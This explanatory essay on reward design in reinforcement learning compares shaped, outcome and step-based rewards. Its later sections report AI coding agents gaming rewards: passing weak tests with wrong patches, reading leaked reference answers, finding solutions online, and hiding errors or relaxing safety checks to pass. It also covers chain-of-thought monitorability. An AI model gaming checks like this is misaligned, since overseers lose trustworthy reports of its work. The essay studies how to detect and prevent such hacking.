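Optimisation-based methods are common in research on attacks that change a reward as little as possible to force a chosen policy on the agent. In self-supervised methods, the agent learns its own reward as it trains. Structured rewards include reward machines, which divide a task into stages and give each stage its own reward function.

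No kind of reward in the table has all three properties, but the ratings are general judgements with exceptions. For example, the corridor's hand-made bonus of 0.1 happened to be invariant.

The most important rating for this view is the "no" for potential-based shaping, which Devidze considers less interpretable because it gives a numerical value to every state and action. Keeping the shaping term separate from the task reward is less useful when people have to work with the total. In one of the thesis's examples, a student in an educational game receives the points without seeing how the designer arrived at them. In another, an engineer checking a reward for tampering can't skip the shaping term, because an attacker could have changed any number in it.

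### How ExpRD designs a reward

ExpRD, which Devidze and three co-authors first published in 2021, is meant to achieve all three properties at once. The designer starts with full knowledge of the environment, the task reward and the optimal policies, and uses it to write a reward that replaces the original.

The method first restricts the search to rewards that preserve the task. The designer chooses one or more optimal policies as targets. In every state, a target's action must be worth more under the new reward than any action that isn't optimal for the task. The margin must be at least as large as the smallest such margin in that state under the task reward. Any policy that is optimal under the new reward is then also optimal for the task. This guarantee is weaker than potential-based shaping's, because the new reward can rule out some of the task's optimal policies. For example, if two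 routes to a goal are equally short, the new reward may favour one.

The next step is to measure informativeness, using what the thesis calls the h-step optimality gap. This is the advantage of the target's action over some other action when only the immediate reward and the rewards of the next h steps count:

δₕ(s, a) = Qₕ(s, π(s)) − Qₕ(s, a)

Here π is the target policy, and Qₕ(s, a) is the expected discounted reward from taking action a in state s and then following π for h more steps. In state 0 of the corridor, the target steps right and reaches the goal on its fourth move. An agent that first steps left into the wall reaches it on the fifth. Under the task reward, the gap between the two actions is:

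| Further steps counted (h) | Value of right | Value of left | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 or 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.729 | 0 | 0.729 |
| 4 or more | 0.729 | 0.656 | 0.073 |

An agent that looks ahead two further steps or fewer has no reason to prefer going right. But with the optimal values as a potential, every step right scores 0 and a step into the wall scores −0.073, so the gap is 0.073 at every horizon h. Devidze proves in general that, with this potential, the gap at every horizon equals the full gap under the task reward.

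The informativeness score compares the h-step gaps with the full gaps across all states and several values of h. A gap that falls short lowers the score, but one that is larger than necessary doesn't raise it. The best possible score is zero, which the optimal-value potential achieves.

Finally, a budget B limits non-zero rewards to the goal and B other states. Once the designer has chosen those states, finding the reward values with the best score is a concave optimisation problem with linear constraints, which standard software solves efficiently. Choosing the states is harder, because with 48 candidates there are about 1.7 million ways to choose five.

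ExpRD therefore searches greedily. It tries adding each candidate state, computes the best reward values for each case, and keeps the state that improves the score most. It repeats this until the budget runs out. Choosing five states out of 48 this way means solving 230 optimisation problems. Devidze proves that, under some technical assumptions, a slightly modified version of the score improves by at least a certain fraction of the largest possible improvement. A designer who already knows which states matter can choose them by hand and leave only the values to the optimiser.

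### The four-room experiment

Devidze tested these rewards on a grid of 49 squares divided into four rooms connected by narrow gates. The agent earned 10 for reaching the far corner and taking a final step to the right. One move in ten went wrong at random, and the discount factor was 0.95. The table gives the number of training episodes that Q-learning agents needed to reach 25%, 75% and 95% of the total expected task reward, averaged over 40 runs.

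| Reward used in training | Rewarded states | Informativeness score | 25% | 75% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward | 1 | −0.156 | 1,688 | 6,752 | 20,570 |
| Hand-made subgoals | 6 | −0.112 | 1,010 | never | never |
| ExpRD, same subgoals | 6 | −0.107 | 49 | 773 | 14,252 |
| ExpRD, B = 3 | 4 | −0.084 | 177 | 474 | 1,514 |
| ExpRD, B = 5 | 6 | −0.071 | 37 | 280 | 822 |
| Potential from the hand-made reward | 49 | −0.080 | 35 | 79 | 146 |
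| ExpRD, no limit on states | 49 | 0 | 9 | 48 | 90 |
| Optimal-value potential | 49 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 15 |

The hand-made reward covered the four gates and the centre of one room. In those states, it gave 1 for an optimal action and −1 for any other. The agents never reached 75% of the possible reward. A loop like the one in the corridor would explain this. An agent that repeatedly leaves a gate in the right direction and steps back earns 1 on every other move. Ignoring random slips, doing this forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.95²), or about 10.3, which is more than the 10 for finishing.

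When ExpRD chose new values for the same subgoals, the agents did learn the task, but took 14,252 episodes to reach 95%. When it also chose the states, they took 822. The search selected gates without being given any information that gates were important.

These results suggest that the trade-off is gradual. Rewarding three extra states cuts the training needed from 20,570 episodes to 1,514, and rewarding two more cuts it to 822. How much of the possible speedup this achieves depends on the measure. With B = 5, the designer saves 96% of the episodes that the optimal-value potential would save. But learning is only 25 times as fast as under the task reward, while with the optimal-value potential it is about 1,370 times as fast. A designer who can run 822 episodes can stop at six rewarded states, but one who needs learning to be another 55 times as fast would have to reward many more.

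The informativeness score is only a rough guide to learning speed. ExpRD with five extra states scores slightly higher than the potential that Devidze computed from the hand-made reward, yet agents learned more than five times faster with the potential. Learning also took 90 episodes with one of the two rewards that scored perfectly and 15 with the other.

A second task had many more states. The agent moved along a line and had to pick up a key near one end, then reach a goal at the other. Devidze divided the line into 20 intervals, which gave 40 states because the agent either had the key or didn't, then ran ExpRD on this coarse version and applied the result to the original task. The agents didn't learn under the task reward but learned well under an ExpRD reward with B = 5. One of that reward's largest values was for picking up the key at its location, which a reader would immediately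 recognise as a sensible subgoal. The rewards also helped an agent that used a neural network and saw its exact position, though somewhat less. The guarantee becomes approximate when a designer simplifies the states in this way, and it may not hold at all for the neural network.

### The most informative reward contains the solution

The reward that gave the fastest learning in the four rooms also took the most knowledge to write, because the designer needed the optimal values, and a designer who has those has already solved the task. A person with a printed copy of that reward could get an optimal policy without any training by picking the highest-scoring action in each state.

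The strongest argument for the view starts with an agent that considers only the immediate reward. For this agent to act optimally, the reward must be highest for an optimal action in every state. In chess, it would have to single out a best move in every position. Such a reward contains at least as much information as a policy, whether or not it is built from potentials. One reason to inspect rewards is that an objective can be much simpler than the policy that achieves it, and a reward this informative loses that advantage.

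With a reward in between, such as one on five states, the agent has to find its own way from one rewarded state to the next, and the designer has less to write down. But ExpRD also needs the solution, because it uses the optimal policies and values to decide where its few rewards should go. The four-room results therefore show how briefly a designer can summarise a known solution for a learner. They don't show that a designer could place five rewards well in a task nobody has solved. Devidze acknowledges that an optimal policy may not be available in practice, and suggests using approximate values instead. A designer who does have the solution may also be able to pass it on in some way other than through the reward.

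The lock example shows that an informative reward can still be short. "1 for each correct choice" takes one line to write, although the program that decides which choices are correct must contain the combination. A reader who trusts that program doesn't need to see the combination, but anyone else has just as much to check as before.

### What a count of rewarded states leaves out

The four-room experiments measured how fast agents learned, and didn't test whether people found the sparser rewards easier to understand.

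As with the corridor's two bonuses, counting the rewarded states misses the most important difference. The hand-made reward and ExpRD's version of it put rewards on the same six states, but agents learned the task under only one of them. A reviewer would see two short lists of similar numbers, and would have to solve the task or trust the optimiser to find out which was safe. The potential-based rewards covered all 49 states, so they take longer to read, but a reviewer can verify that they are safe from their form alone.

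The count also depends on how the designer describes the environment. In the key task, ExpRD's reward covered a few intervals of the line. Position in the agent's actual environment is continuous, so the same reward is non-zero at infinitely many points there. It is no harder to read, since a person would still describe it as a few intervals.

Later work by the same group relaxed the limit on how many states could carry a reward. In *Informativeness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning*, Devidze, Kamalaruban and Singla (2024) introduced ExpAdaRD, which lets the designer impose other kinds of structure. In the four-room task, they divided the grid into ten blocks and required the reward for each action to be the same throughout a block. In the key task, they used a small decision tree to group states by the agent's location and whether it had the key. A reward with this kind of structure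 can cover every state and still be simple to describe.

ExpAdaRD also changes the reward as the agent learns. It scores possible rewards using the actions that the agent currently takes in each state. A reward scores higher if it is larger for the better of those actions, as measured against the target policy. States that both the agent and the target policy visit often count most. In both tasks, agents learned faster with ExpAdaRD than with ExpRD or the task reward. The advantage was larger for a group of agents that started with different bad habits, because a fixed reward can't suit all of them.

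This speed also makes the reward harder to read. In the main experiments, the designer's program could revise the reward every five episodes, so a run of 200,000 episodes could involve 40,000 versions. Each version has a simple structure and must satisfy the invariance constraints, but an overseer who wanted to know what the agent had learned from would have to read a long series of them. Revising the reward only every 1,000 episodes would reduce the number to 200, and Devidze reports that this didn't hurt overall performance. Devidze and colleagues note that both environments were simple, that they had chosen the blocks and trees by hand, and that changing rewards could make learning unstable.

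### When a simpler objective is safe

A designer might instead try to make the reward more legible by simplifying the objective, leaving out minor terms or ignoring fine distinctions. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a simpler reward can safely replace the true one. They call two rewards hackable if the rewards rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Otherwise, switching to a policy that scores higher on the simpler reward never lowers the true reward.

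Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. Suppose a simpler reward leaves out the kitchen. If the robot always cleans a fixed set of rooms, the simpler reward and the full reward never rank two sets in opposite orders, although one may score them equally when the other doesn't. If the simpler reward also leaves out the bedroom, it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, while the full reward ranks them the other way round.

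Whether a reward can safely ignore differences in value also depends on what the rooms are worth. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a reward of 1 for each room is safe. If the kitchen is worth 3, the same reward is hackable, because the attic and bedroom together earn more reward than the kitchen alone but are worth only 2.5.

Even the safe cases fail if the robot can act at random. In one such case, all three rooms are worth 1 and the simpler reward leaves out the kitchen. One robot cleans only the kitchen every day. Another has a one-in-six chance each day of cleaning the whole house, and otherwise cleans nothing. The first robot averages 1 a day under the full reward and the second averages 1/2. Under the simpler reward, the first averages 0 and the second 1/3, so the two rewards rank the robots in opposite orders.

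| Policy | True reward per day | Simpler reward per day |
|---|---|---|
| Kitchen only | 1 | 0 |
| Whole house, one day in six | 0.5 | 0.33 |

The simpler reward gives a higher score to the robot that does half as much good. Skalse and colleagues prove that if an agent may use any policy, including random ones, two rewards are always hackable in this way unless they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. For policies that can flip a coin at the start, the proof uses the same method as the example. An agent can reach any value between those of the best and worst policies by mixing the two in different proportions. If two rewards place some policy at different points between worst and best, some mixture falls between those points, and the two rewards rank it differently against that policy.

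The result still holds if we consider only policies that score well under the simpler reward, or if we allow only a little randomness. It changes only for certain restricted sets of policies. For any finite set of policies that don't all behave alike, such as all deterministic policies in a finite environment, some reward ranks them differently from the true reward without reversing any preference or treating them all as equal.

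Skalse and colleagues call a reward a simplification of the true reward only if it turns some preferences between policies into ties, reverses none, and keeps all existing ties. A simplification may not exist if the true reward already has many ties between policies that behave differently. In an environment with two states and two actions, they found that a simplification could make two of the four deterministic policies equal, but that making three equal always made all four equal. A simplification is not necessarily easier to read. For example, one of theirs gives the four state-action pairs the rewards 0, 3, 2 and 1.

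These theorems are consistent with the guarantee for potential-based shaping, which preserves the whole ranking of policies and is therefore unhackable. ExpRD preserves only the top of the ranking. Unless its reward happens to rank all policies as the task does, it must rank some of them in the wrong order. An agent that trains to the end reaches a policy that is optimal for the task, but one that stops early may have improved its designed reward while getting worse at the task.

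The definition doesn't measure how often this happens, and it is strict enough to exaggerate the danger. Two rewards are hackable if they rank even one pair of policies in opposite orders, even if the difference is tiny or the agent is unlikely to find either policy. Skalse and colleagues give the example of an agent learning to wash dishes. A policy that solves climate change might score badly on dishes and very well by the true reward, which makes the rewards hackable, but the agent is very unlikely to discover it. They suggest that future work should count only reversals above a certain size, or weight them by how likely they are to come up in training.

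## The view that only outcomes should be rewarded

A designer who doubts that guidance can be both safe and readable can leave it out of the reward. On this view, the reward should define only success, and the learner should work out how to achieve it. The corridor's original reward, 1 for reaching state 4, is an example. It takes one line to write and contains no guidance that a reader would have to separate from the task. If training succeeds, the reader also knows where the agent will end up.

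The obvious drawback of rewarding only success is slow learning. An agent choosing at random needs about a million attempts to open the lock with 20 choices. People who hold this view accept that the learner may need help, but think it should come from something other than the reward.

### What to achieve, not how

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto give the best-known version of this advice in their textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018). In the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, they tell designers to use the reward to communicate "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved". Their example is a chess program, which should earn reward for winning but not for taking pieces or controlling the centre of the board. A program rewarded for these subgoals may find a way to reach them without winning. Suppose a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and each captured piece 0.3. A program that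 captures ten pieces and then loses earns 2, while one that captures three and wins earns 1.9.

A potential-based version of the same bonus would avoid this problem, so the example counts against careless guidance more than against all guidance. Sutton and Barto don't object to giving the agent prior knowledge, but they recommend putting it in the agent's initial policy or initial value estimates. Wiewiora showed that, for a learner that keeps a table of values, putting it in the initial value estimates is equivalent to potential-based shaping. In that case, the two views disagree only about where the designer should put the guidance.

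Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig make a similar point about a robot vacuum cleaner in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. If the designer measures performance by the amount of dirt the robot cleans up, the robot can score well by dumping the dirt on the floor and cleaning it up again. Suppose cleaning up a pile and dumping it each take one step, and a shift lasts 1,000 steps. A robot that cleans up the pile once earns 1, and a robot that keeps dumping it and cleaning it up earns 500. Russell and Norvig suggest rewarding a clean floor at each step instead. The first robot then earns 1,000 and the second still earns 500. Their general rule is to base the measure on what the designer wants in the environment, rather than on how the agent should behave.

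Rewarding outcomes doesn't always mean rewarding rarely. The clean-floor reward arrives on almost every step, and Sutton and Barto's examples include a walking robot that earns reward in proportion to its forward motion. When the thing a designer wants accumulates over time, a reward can be dense and still contain no guidance. Learnability and legibility conflict most in tasks such as chess or proving a theorem, where nothing is achieved until the end.

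An outcome reward can also fail to capture the goal. In one of Sutton and Barto's exercises, a robot earns 1 for escaping from a maze and 0 at all other times, with no discounting, and it stops improving. Every successful run earns 1, whether it takes 50 steps or 5,000, so the reward doesn't favor faster escapes. A penalty of 1 per step would fix this. Russell and Norvig describe a subtler gap in the clean-floor measure. A robot that does a mediocre job all the time can have the same average cleanliness as one that works hard and takes long breaks, though the designer may well prefer one.

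### Tests and known answers as rewards for language models

In language-model training, the outcome is usually an answer that a program can check. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on questions with such answers. A researcher quoted in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) said that almost all reinforcement learning on language models in 2025 might have drawn on DeepSeek's work in some way.

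DeepSeek avoided using reward models, which are neural networks trained to score answers, for reasoning tasks. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that the company had found these models, whether they scored results or steps, prone to reward hacking in large-scale training, where a high reward is earned in a way that defeats the designer's purpose. Retraining the reward model would also have taken a lot of computing power and complicated training.

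Another reason the company did not shape the reasoning itself was that it suspected human ways of solving problems might limit what the model could discover. It therefore also skipped the usual first stage of training on worked examples. R1-Zero's first-attempt accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

The model's starting accuracy helps explain why such a sparse reward worked. If a model answers a question correctly 15.6% of the time, a group of 16 answers will contain at least one correct answer about 93% of the time, which gives the algorithm something to reinforce. The agent at the lock started with no knowledge and almost never succeeded, whereas a language model's initial policy already contains prior knowledge learned from an enormous amount of text. Sutton and Barto recommended the initial policy as one place to put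 such knowledge.

Rewarding only the final answer can reinforce bad reasoning that happens to reach the right result. The usual defence is that sound reasoning is right more often, so training favours it on average without examining it. Suppose half of a model's answers to a question use sound reasoning and are right 90% of the time, while the other half use flawed reasoning and are right 30% of the time. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the average score is 0.6 and the standard deviation is about 0.49. An answer's advantage is its score minus the average, divided by the standard deviation. This averages about +0.61 for answers with sound reasoning and −0.61 for those with flawed reasoning. However, a right answer reached by flawed reasoning still gets about +0.82, as much as one reached by sound reasoning. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes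 Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that this training encourages correct reasoning, but they note a continuing debate over whether it improves reasoning or only makes a model better at producing solutions it could already find.

Rewarding only outcomes may also keep a model's written reasoning more useful to overseers, because the model has no direct incentive to make that reasoning look good. Recent evidence suggests that this helps but isn't enough, since *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) identifies faults in the outcome reward as another cause of hard-to-monitor reasoning. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) proposes training models to reason more readably without direct feedback from a monitor.

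R1 is the standard example of outcome rewards, but its full reward had several other terms. DeepSeek found that R1-Zero's reasoning was often hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so for R1 it added a reward equal to the share of words in the intended language. This slightly reduced performance, but people preferred the result. DeepSeek also used reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness, which no simple rule can check. It introduced the preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because more steps could lead to reward hacking. The helpfulness model scored only the final summary, to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning, but the harmlessness model scored the reasoning too.

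### The test suite behind a one-line reward

The main objection to this view is that outcome rewards are more complicated than they look. The rule "1 if the code passes the tests" fits on one line, but its meaning depends on the whole test suite. If a suite tests a sorting program on only three lists, it accepts any program that handles those three correctly, including one that stores the three answers and can't sort anything else. To know what the reward favours, a reader has to study the tests, work out what they leave unchecked, and read the program that runs them.

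Tests can be too strict as well as too lenient. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) cites an OpenAI audit of 138 hard tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which models fix reported problems in open-source software. In at least 59.4% of those tasks, the tests rejected correct solutions. Rajan's own audit measured the opposite error, tests that accept wrong solutions.

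Each task in the benchmark has a description of the problem (the issue), a set of tests, and a reference patch, which contains the code changes that fixed the problem in the real project. Rajan took the first 50 tasks and dropped one whose reference patch didn't pass in the audit's setup. For each of the remaining 49, a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, saw the issue, the tests that a fix had to pass, and the first 30 lines of the reference patch. It then proposed up to three patches meant to pass the tests without solving the problem.

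A patch that passes the tests might be a correct fix, so Rajan compared each one with the reference patch. Rajan first removed copies of the reference. For the rest, another model wrote a short program that ran the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs, and Rajan looked for results that differed from the reference's. The attacker passed the tests on 14 of the 49 tasks, but on three of them only by making the same fix as the reference. On the other 11 (22.4% of the 49), the tests accepted a patch that behaved differently. Rajan then repeated the attack with a stronger model, three times with the reference excerpt and three times without it.

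| Attacker | Tasks that accepted a patch with different behaviour | Tasks where the difference appeared on an input stated in the issue |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, reference hidden | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The tests were the same in every row, so the rate depends on the attacker as well as the suite. A suite that is adequate for one model may not be adequate for the next. The last row is the closest to ordinary training, in which the model doesn't see the reference. The right-hand column is a stricter measure of error, because a patch can differ from the reference on some obscure input and still be a valid fix. The sample was small and came from two software projects, and the probes may have missed some differences.

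These attacks show what the tests allow, which is not the same as what models do when they are trying to solve the task. Rajan therefore also examined data from the training of a coding agent called SWE-agent-LM-32B. Its developers had fine-tuned it on 5,016 trajectories, or records of attempts at a task, and had kept each one because the resulting patch passed the tests. The tests had in effect acted as the reward. Rajan ran 873 patches whose text differed from the reference fix, with these results:

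- 530 (60.7%) behaved differently from the reference on some input
- 169 (19.4%) did so on an input that the issue described
- 60 (6.9%) were wrong fixes, in the judgement of a model that reviewed those 169

The wrong fixes included a login component that skipped two of its security checks and a registry that loaded only 400 of its 589 entries. A second model reviewed the 169 cases independently, but no person labelled any of them. Both models classified the same 6.4% of the 873 patches as wrong, and 10.5% were classified as wrong by at least one model.

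Other data gave lower rates. On a newer benchmark, DeepSWE, wrong patches passed the tests for 9 of 112 tasks in a single round of attacks, while only 12 of 1,344 passing patches from leading models, or 0.9%, were wrong. Rajan calls these counts lower bounds. They also come from finished models, and reinforcement learning could raise the rate by repeatedly rewarding any shortcut that works. The evidence on how much harm this does is mixed. Rajan cites an experiment in which weak tests changed performance on new problems by only 0.20 points, but also research finding that reward hacking learned in coding tasks can spread to other kinds of misbehaviour.

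### Keeping the tests sound during training

Sutton and Barto treat the reward calculation as external to the agent because it defines the task and the agent must not be able to change it. This is easy to arrange in a chess program, but a coding agent can run commands and edit files, often on the same machine where the grader later checks its work, so engineers have to isolate the grader from the agent.

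Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, describe how much work this took when they trained teams of language-model agents in 147 environments, each a family of tasks with its own tools and grader. The agents could change almost any file in their workspace, so the researchers kept reference answers on a separate server and trusted nothing in the workspace. They audited the training records every one to three days, covering 10,000 to 100,000 sessions each time. Over the whole run, they made 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories. The table shows how many environments needed fixes for some of the main kinds of fault. An environment could have more than one kind.

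| Kind of fault | Environments |
|---|---|
| The model could see reference answers, scoring criteria or hidden test names | 60 |
| Wrong grading, or tasks that nobody could pass | 34 |
| Honest work blocked, or its results hidden | 23 |
| Constant or trivial answers earned much of the score | 16 |
| An existing tool did work that the agent was meant to program itself | 15 |
| The agent could recover a solution from its surroundings | 14 |
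| A model used as a grader failed | 11 |
| Stored answers replaced a working program | 2 |

Some of these faults badly distorted the reward. In one environment, a program that reported an error for every input scored 75% of the best honest result, and 53 of 225 sessions ended with exactly that score. In another, a table of stored answers scored 1,247, while the best honest program scored 289. Fixing one fault often led agents to another. After the researchers removed solutions from one environment's files, 24 of 66 sessions in an audit found them online. Those sessions averaged a score of 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the rest.

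The researchers first noticed many kinds of fault in the training records rather than in code reviews. This matters for legibility because experienced engineers had read the graders and missed problems that the agents then found. The researchers also learned to look for signs that don't require reading every test, such as many sessions ending on the same score. They recommend checking in advance that trivial strategies, such as submitting nothing or always giving the same answer, score about zero.

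Xiaomi did more of this work before training began. According to *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), its report on a family of large models, a coding agent attempted each task four times. An auditing agent then compared the attempts, the tests and the task description, looking for wrong solutions that had passed and correct ones that had failed. If a task had a reference patch, its tests had to give the same results in eight repeated runs. Another agent searched the environments for ways to cheat and found many that Xiaomi had not seen in earlier training. Engineers repaired the environments until the agent could find no more.

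Xiaomi kept checking for hacks during training and gave confirmed hacks zero reward. Confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of attempts throughout. Each training step used about 25,000 attempts, so just under 2% could still mean several hundred hacks per step, not counting any the checks missed.

*IQuest-Q1* (2026), a report on another coding model, describes similar precautions. A reference solution must pass the tests, and a solution that does nothing must fail. The developers also restrict what agents can access while they work, and remove confirmed cheating from the training data. When an attempt fails, they find the cause before training on it. The model learns from its own mistakes, but the developers exclude failures caused by the environment and samples with a faulty grader. Otherwise, the model could be penalised for correct work.

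A short outcome reward needs a lot of supporting code and continual inspection. This weakens the claim that outcome rewards are easy to read, but it isn't a clear reason to prefer shaped rewards. A shaped reward for the same task would still need a sound test of success, and a reader would also have to check the parts that guide learning.

### Settling faults by running code

Defenders of outcome rewards can reply that suspected faults in a test suite can at least be checked. Someone who thinks the tests accept a wrong program can run that program and a reference solution on the same input and compare the results. They can then add a test that the reference solution passes and the wrong program fails. A quality score of 7 out of 10 cannot be checked this way, because two reviewers can disagree about it without either being demonstrably wrong.

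Rajan's attempts to repair weak tests support this reply. A language model wrote new tests to block the bad patches that the weak tests had accepted, but 65 of the 105 new tests with a clear result (61.9%) failed on the reference patch, so they would have rejected a correct fix. Another model then judged whether the new tests blocked the bad patches. In 61 of the cases where it decided that they did, running the code could settle the question, and the model was wrong in 30. In one run, it reported that seven of eight tasks had been repaired, but running the code confirmed only one. Xiaomi decided against using a model as the judge in its security tasks for a similar reason, since the same submission could get different verdicts in different runs.

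Checking by execution can also work on a large scale. Rajan found 324 wrong fixes in the SWE-agent-LM-32B training data and, for 290 of them, produced a test that the reference passed and the wrong fix failed.

Running two programs can show that they behave differently, but somebody still has to decide which behaviour is right. Of the 169 patches that differed from the reference on an input described in the issue, the first reviewer judged 60 wrong, 91 harmless and 18 unclear. Fifteen of the harmless patches followed the issue more closely than the reference did. Running the programs narrowed the dispute to a few specific inputs, which are much easier to judge than a whole program, but the final decision depended on what the issue meant.

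Tests also miss qualities that are hard to express as a correct result. Xiaomi found that models trained on test results alone increasingly wrote code that hid errors, relaxed safety checks on inputs or added speculative workarounds. These changes made the code more likely to pass but harder to maintain. For some tasks, the company therefore multiplied the test result by two scores from a grading model, one for the solution's quality and one for how the agent worked. An attempt that failed the tests still received zero reward, so the scores could only distinguish between passing attempts. Grading accounted for 12.7% of the cost of training the larger model, or about $330,000 of $2.6 million.

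## The view that rewarding steps makes intent clearer

A score for the final answer doesn't show a reader which methods the designer would accept. A model that guesses the answer to a physics problem and then checks that the guess fits gets the same score as one that derives the answer. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), a paper on science benchmarks, conjectures that training on such scores encourages models to guess and check, because that scores better than giving up, but it has no training experiment to support this. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) treats the lack of a check on the method as a fault in the reward. If the correct answer has leaked into the prompt, a model can copy it, write a plausible derivation around it and still get full marks.

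On this view, a dense reward can be easier to read than a sparse one because it shows which steps people approve of. Suppose a teacher's marking scheme gives points for setting up the equation, solving it and checking the units. It is longer than "full marks for 42", but it gives a student a much better idea of what the teacher wants. The steps are part of the aim, so a reader doesn't have to separate the two. Likewise, someone deciding whether to trust medical advice needs sound reasons as well as a correct diagnosis.

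### Scoring the steps of a solution

Process supervision means scoring each step of a model's written reasoning. In 2022 Uesato and colleagues compared it with outcome supervision on school-level maths problems. The two approaches led to similar rates of wrong final answers, and outcome supervision needed fewer labels. To get sound reasoning, however, the researchers needed step labels or a reward model that imitated them. Their best models cut the rate of wrong final answers from the previous best of 16.8% to 12.7%. Among solutions with the right final answer, the share with faulty reasoning fell from 14.0% to 3.4%.

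Lightman and colleagues did this on a larger scale in 2023. People labelled about 800,000 steps in model-written solutions to competition problems, and the researchers trained a process reward model, a neural network that predicts such labels. They scored each solution by multiplying the network's estimated probabilities that each step was correct. Ten steps at 0.98 each give a score of 0.82, which falls to 0.25 if one step drops to 0.3. When the researchers used these scores to pick one solution per problem from a large pool, 78.2% of the picks were correct, compared with 72.4% when they used a reward model trained on final answers. They didn't train the solution-writing model on the scores, so the experiment didn't test whether a model could learn to exploit them.

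Hand labelling is expensive, so later researchers looked for ways to automate it. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes methods that label each step with the chance of success from that point. The methods estimate this chance from repeated completions, as in Singh and colleagues' process reward. The survey also cites a finding by Zhang and colleagues that such labels are often worse than human ones.

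A person's label records whether they judged the step correct, while an automatic label records how often one particular model succeeds from that point. An automatic label can therefore be high for a wrong step that the model usually recovers from, or low for a correct step if the model can't finish the argument. A process reward model then predicts one of these kinds of label, using a network that nobody can read line by line. The claim that step rewards make intent clearer is therefore strongest for the human judgements. It extends to the network's scores only if they still match those judgements on the text that a model writes during training.

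By 2026, opinion on process reward models was divided. DeepSeek had avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks, and Yang, Jiang and colleagues describe the typical reward for a language model as a single score at the end. But Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (*Reward Under Attack*, 2026) describe process reward models as fast becoming central to reasoning systems, for training and for choosing among answers.

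### Written rubrics

Many tasks have no final answer to check. For these, developers can write a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for one prompt, and have a language model judge whether a response meets each criterion. Criteria with negative weights describe things to avoid. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compute the reward as follows, ignoring the signs of the weights:

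reward = (weight of good criteria met + weight of bad criteria avoided) / total weight

Suppose a rubric for a question about chest pain gives 5 for advice to call an ambulance, 3 for asking how long the pain has lasted and −4 for recommending a drug dose. A response that only advises calling an ambulance scores (5 + 4)/12 = 0.75. A response that does all three scores 8/12, or about 0.67. A doctor who disagrees with this ranking can see which weight to change, but couldn't if a reward model gave only a score of 0.67. The doctor might also notice that an empty response scores 4/12, because it doesn't recommend a drug dose.

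### Rewards from the structure of a task

A designer can also describe the stages of a task and let a program compute the dense reward. In 2018 Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced reward machines, which are small diagrams of a task's stages. Events in the environment move the task from one stage to another, and each move has a reward. A machine may give no reward until the task ends, but *Reward Machines* (2020) shows how to derive potential-based shaping from it. This method needs only the machine, not the optimal policy that Devidze's ExpRD requires.

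Suppose an agent has to fetch a key and then reach a door. The machine has three stages: no key, has key and done. Reaching the door with the key earns 1 and everything else earns 0. The program treats the machine as a tiny task of its own in which the agent can cause any event at will, and computes the best return v from each stage. With γ = 0.9:

- done: v = 0
- has key: v = 1
- no key: v = 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9

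*Reward Machines* then sets the potential Φ to −v. *Adversarial Attacks to Reward Machine-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes the same method with Φ = v. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, use the number of stages minus the number of moves still needed, which here gives potentials of 1, 2 and 3. Adding the shaping reward γΦ(u′) − Φ(u) for a move from stage u to stage u′ gives these totals:

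| What happens | Task reward | Total with Φ = −v | Total with Φ = v | Total with Φ = 3 − moves needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting without the key | 0 | 0.09 | −0.09 | −0.1 |
| Picking up the key | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Waiting with the key | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| Reaching the door with the key | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1.7 |

The best policy is the same in every column. In the last column, the final stage has a potential of 3 instead of the usual 0, but this machine has only one ending, so the shaped return is always 1 less than 3.7 times the task return.

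A person who saw only the totals would draw very different conclusions from each column. With Φ = −v, the agent seems to be rewarded for waiting and not for picking up the key. Only the last column looks like a list of approved steps. The machine, "key, then door", is easier to read than any of the columns. *Reward Machines* describes a more alarming case, in which an agent must deliver coffee without breaking decorations. Every ending has a potential of 0, so the agent earns 0.9 or 1 for breaking a decoration. It can still earn more by finishing the job, but a reader would have to do the sums to find that out.

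Designers can also write the task in temporal logic, a formal language with terms such as "eventually" and "always". The key task becomes "eventually (key and eventually door)", and a rule against breaking things becomes "always not broken". Camacho and colleagues showed in 2019 how to translate several such languages into reward machines, so a reviewer can read a one-line formula and a program can generate the dense reward from it.

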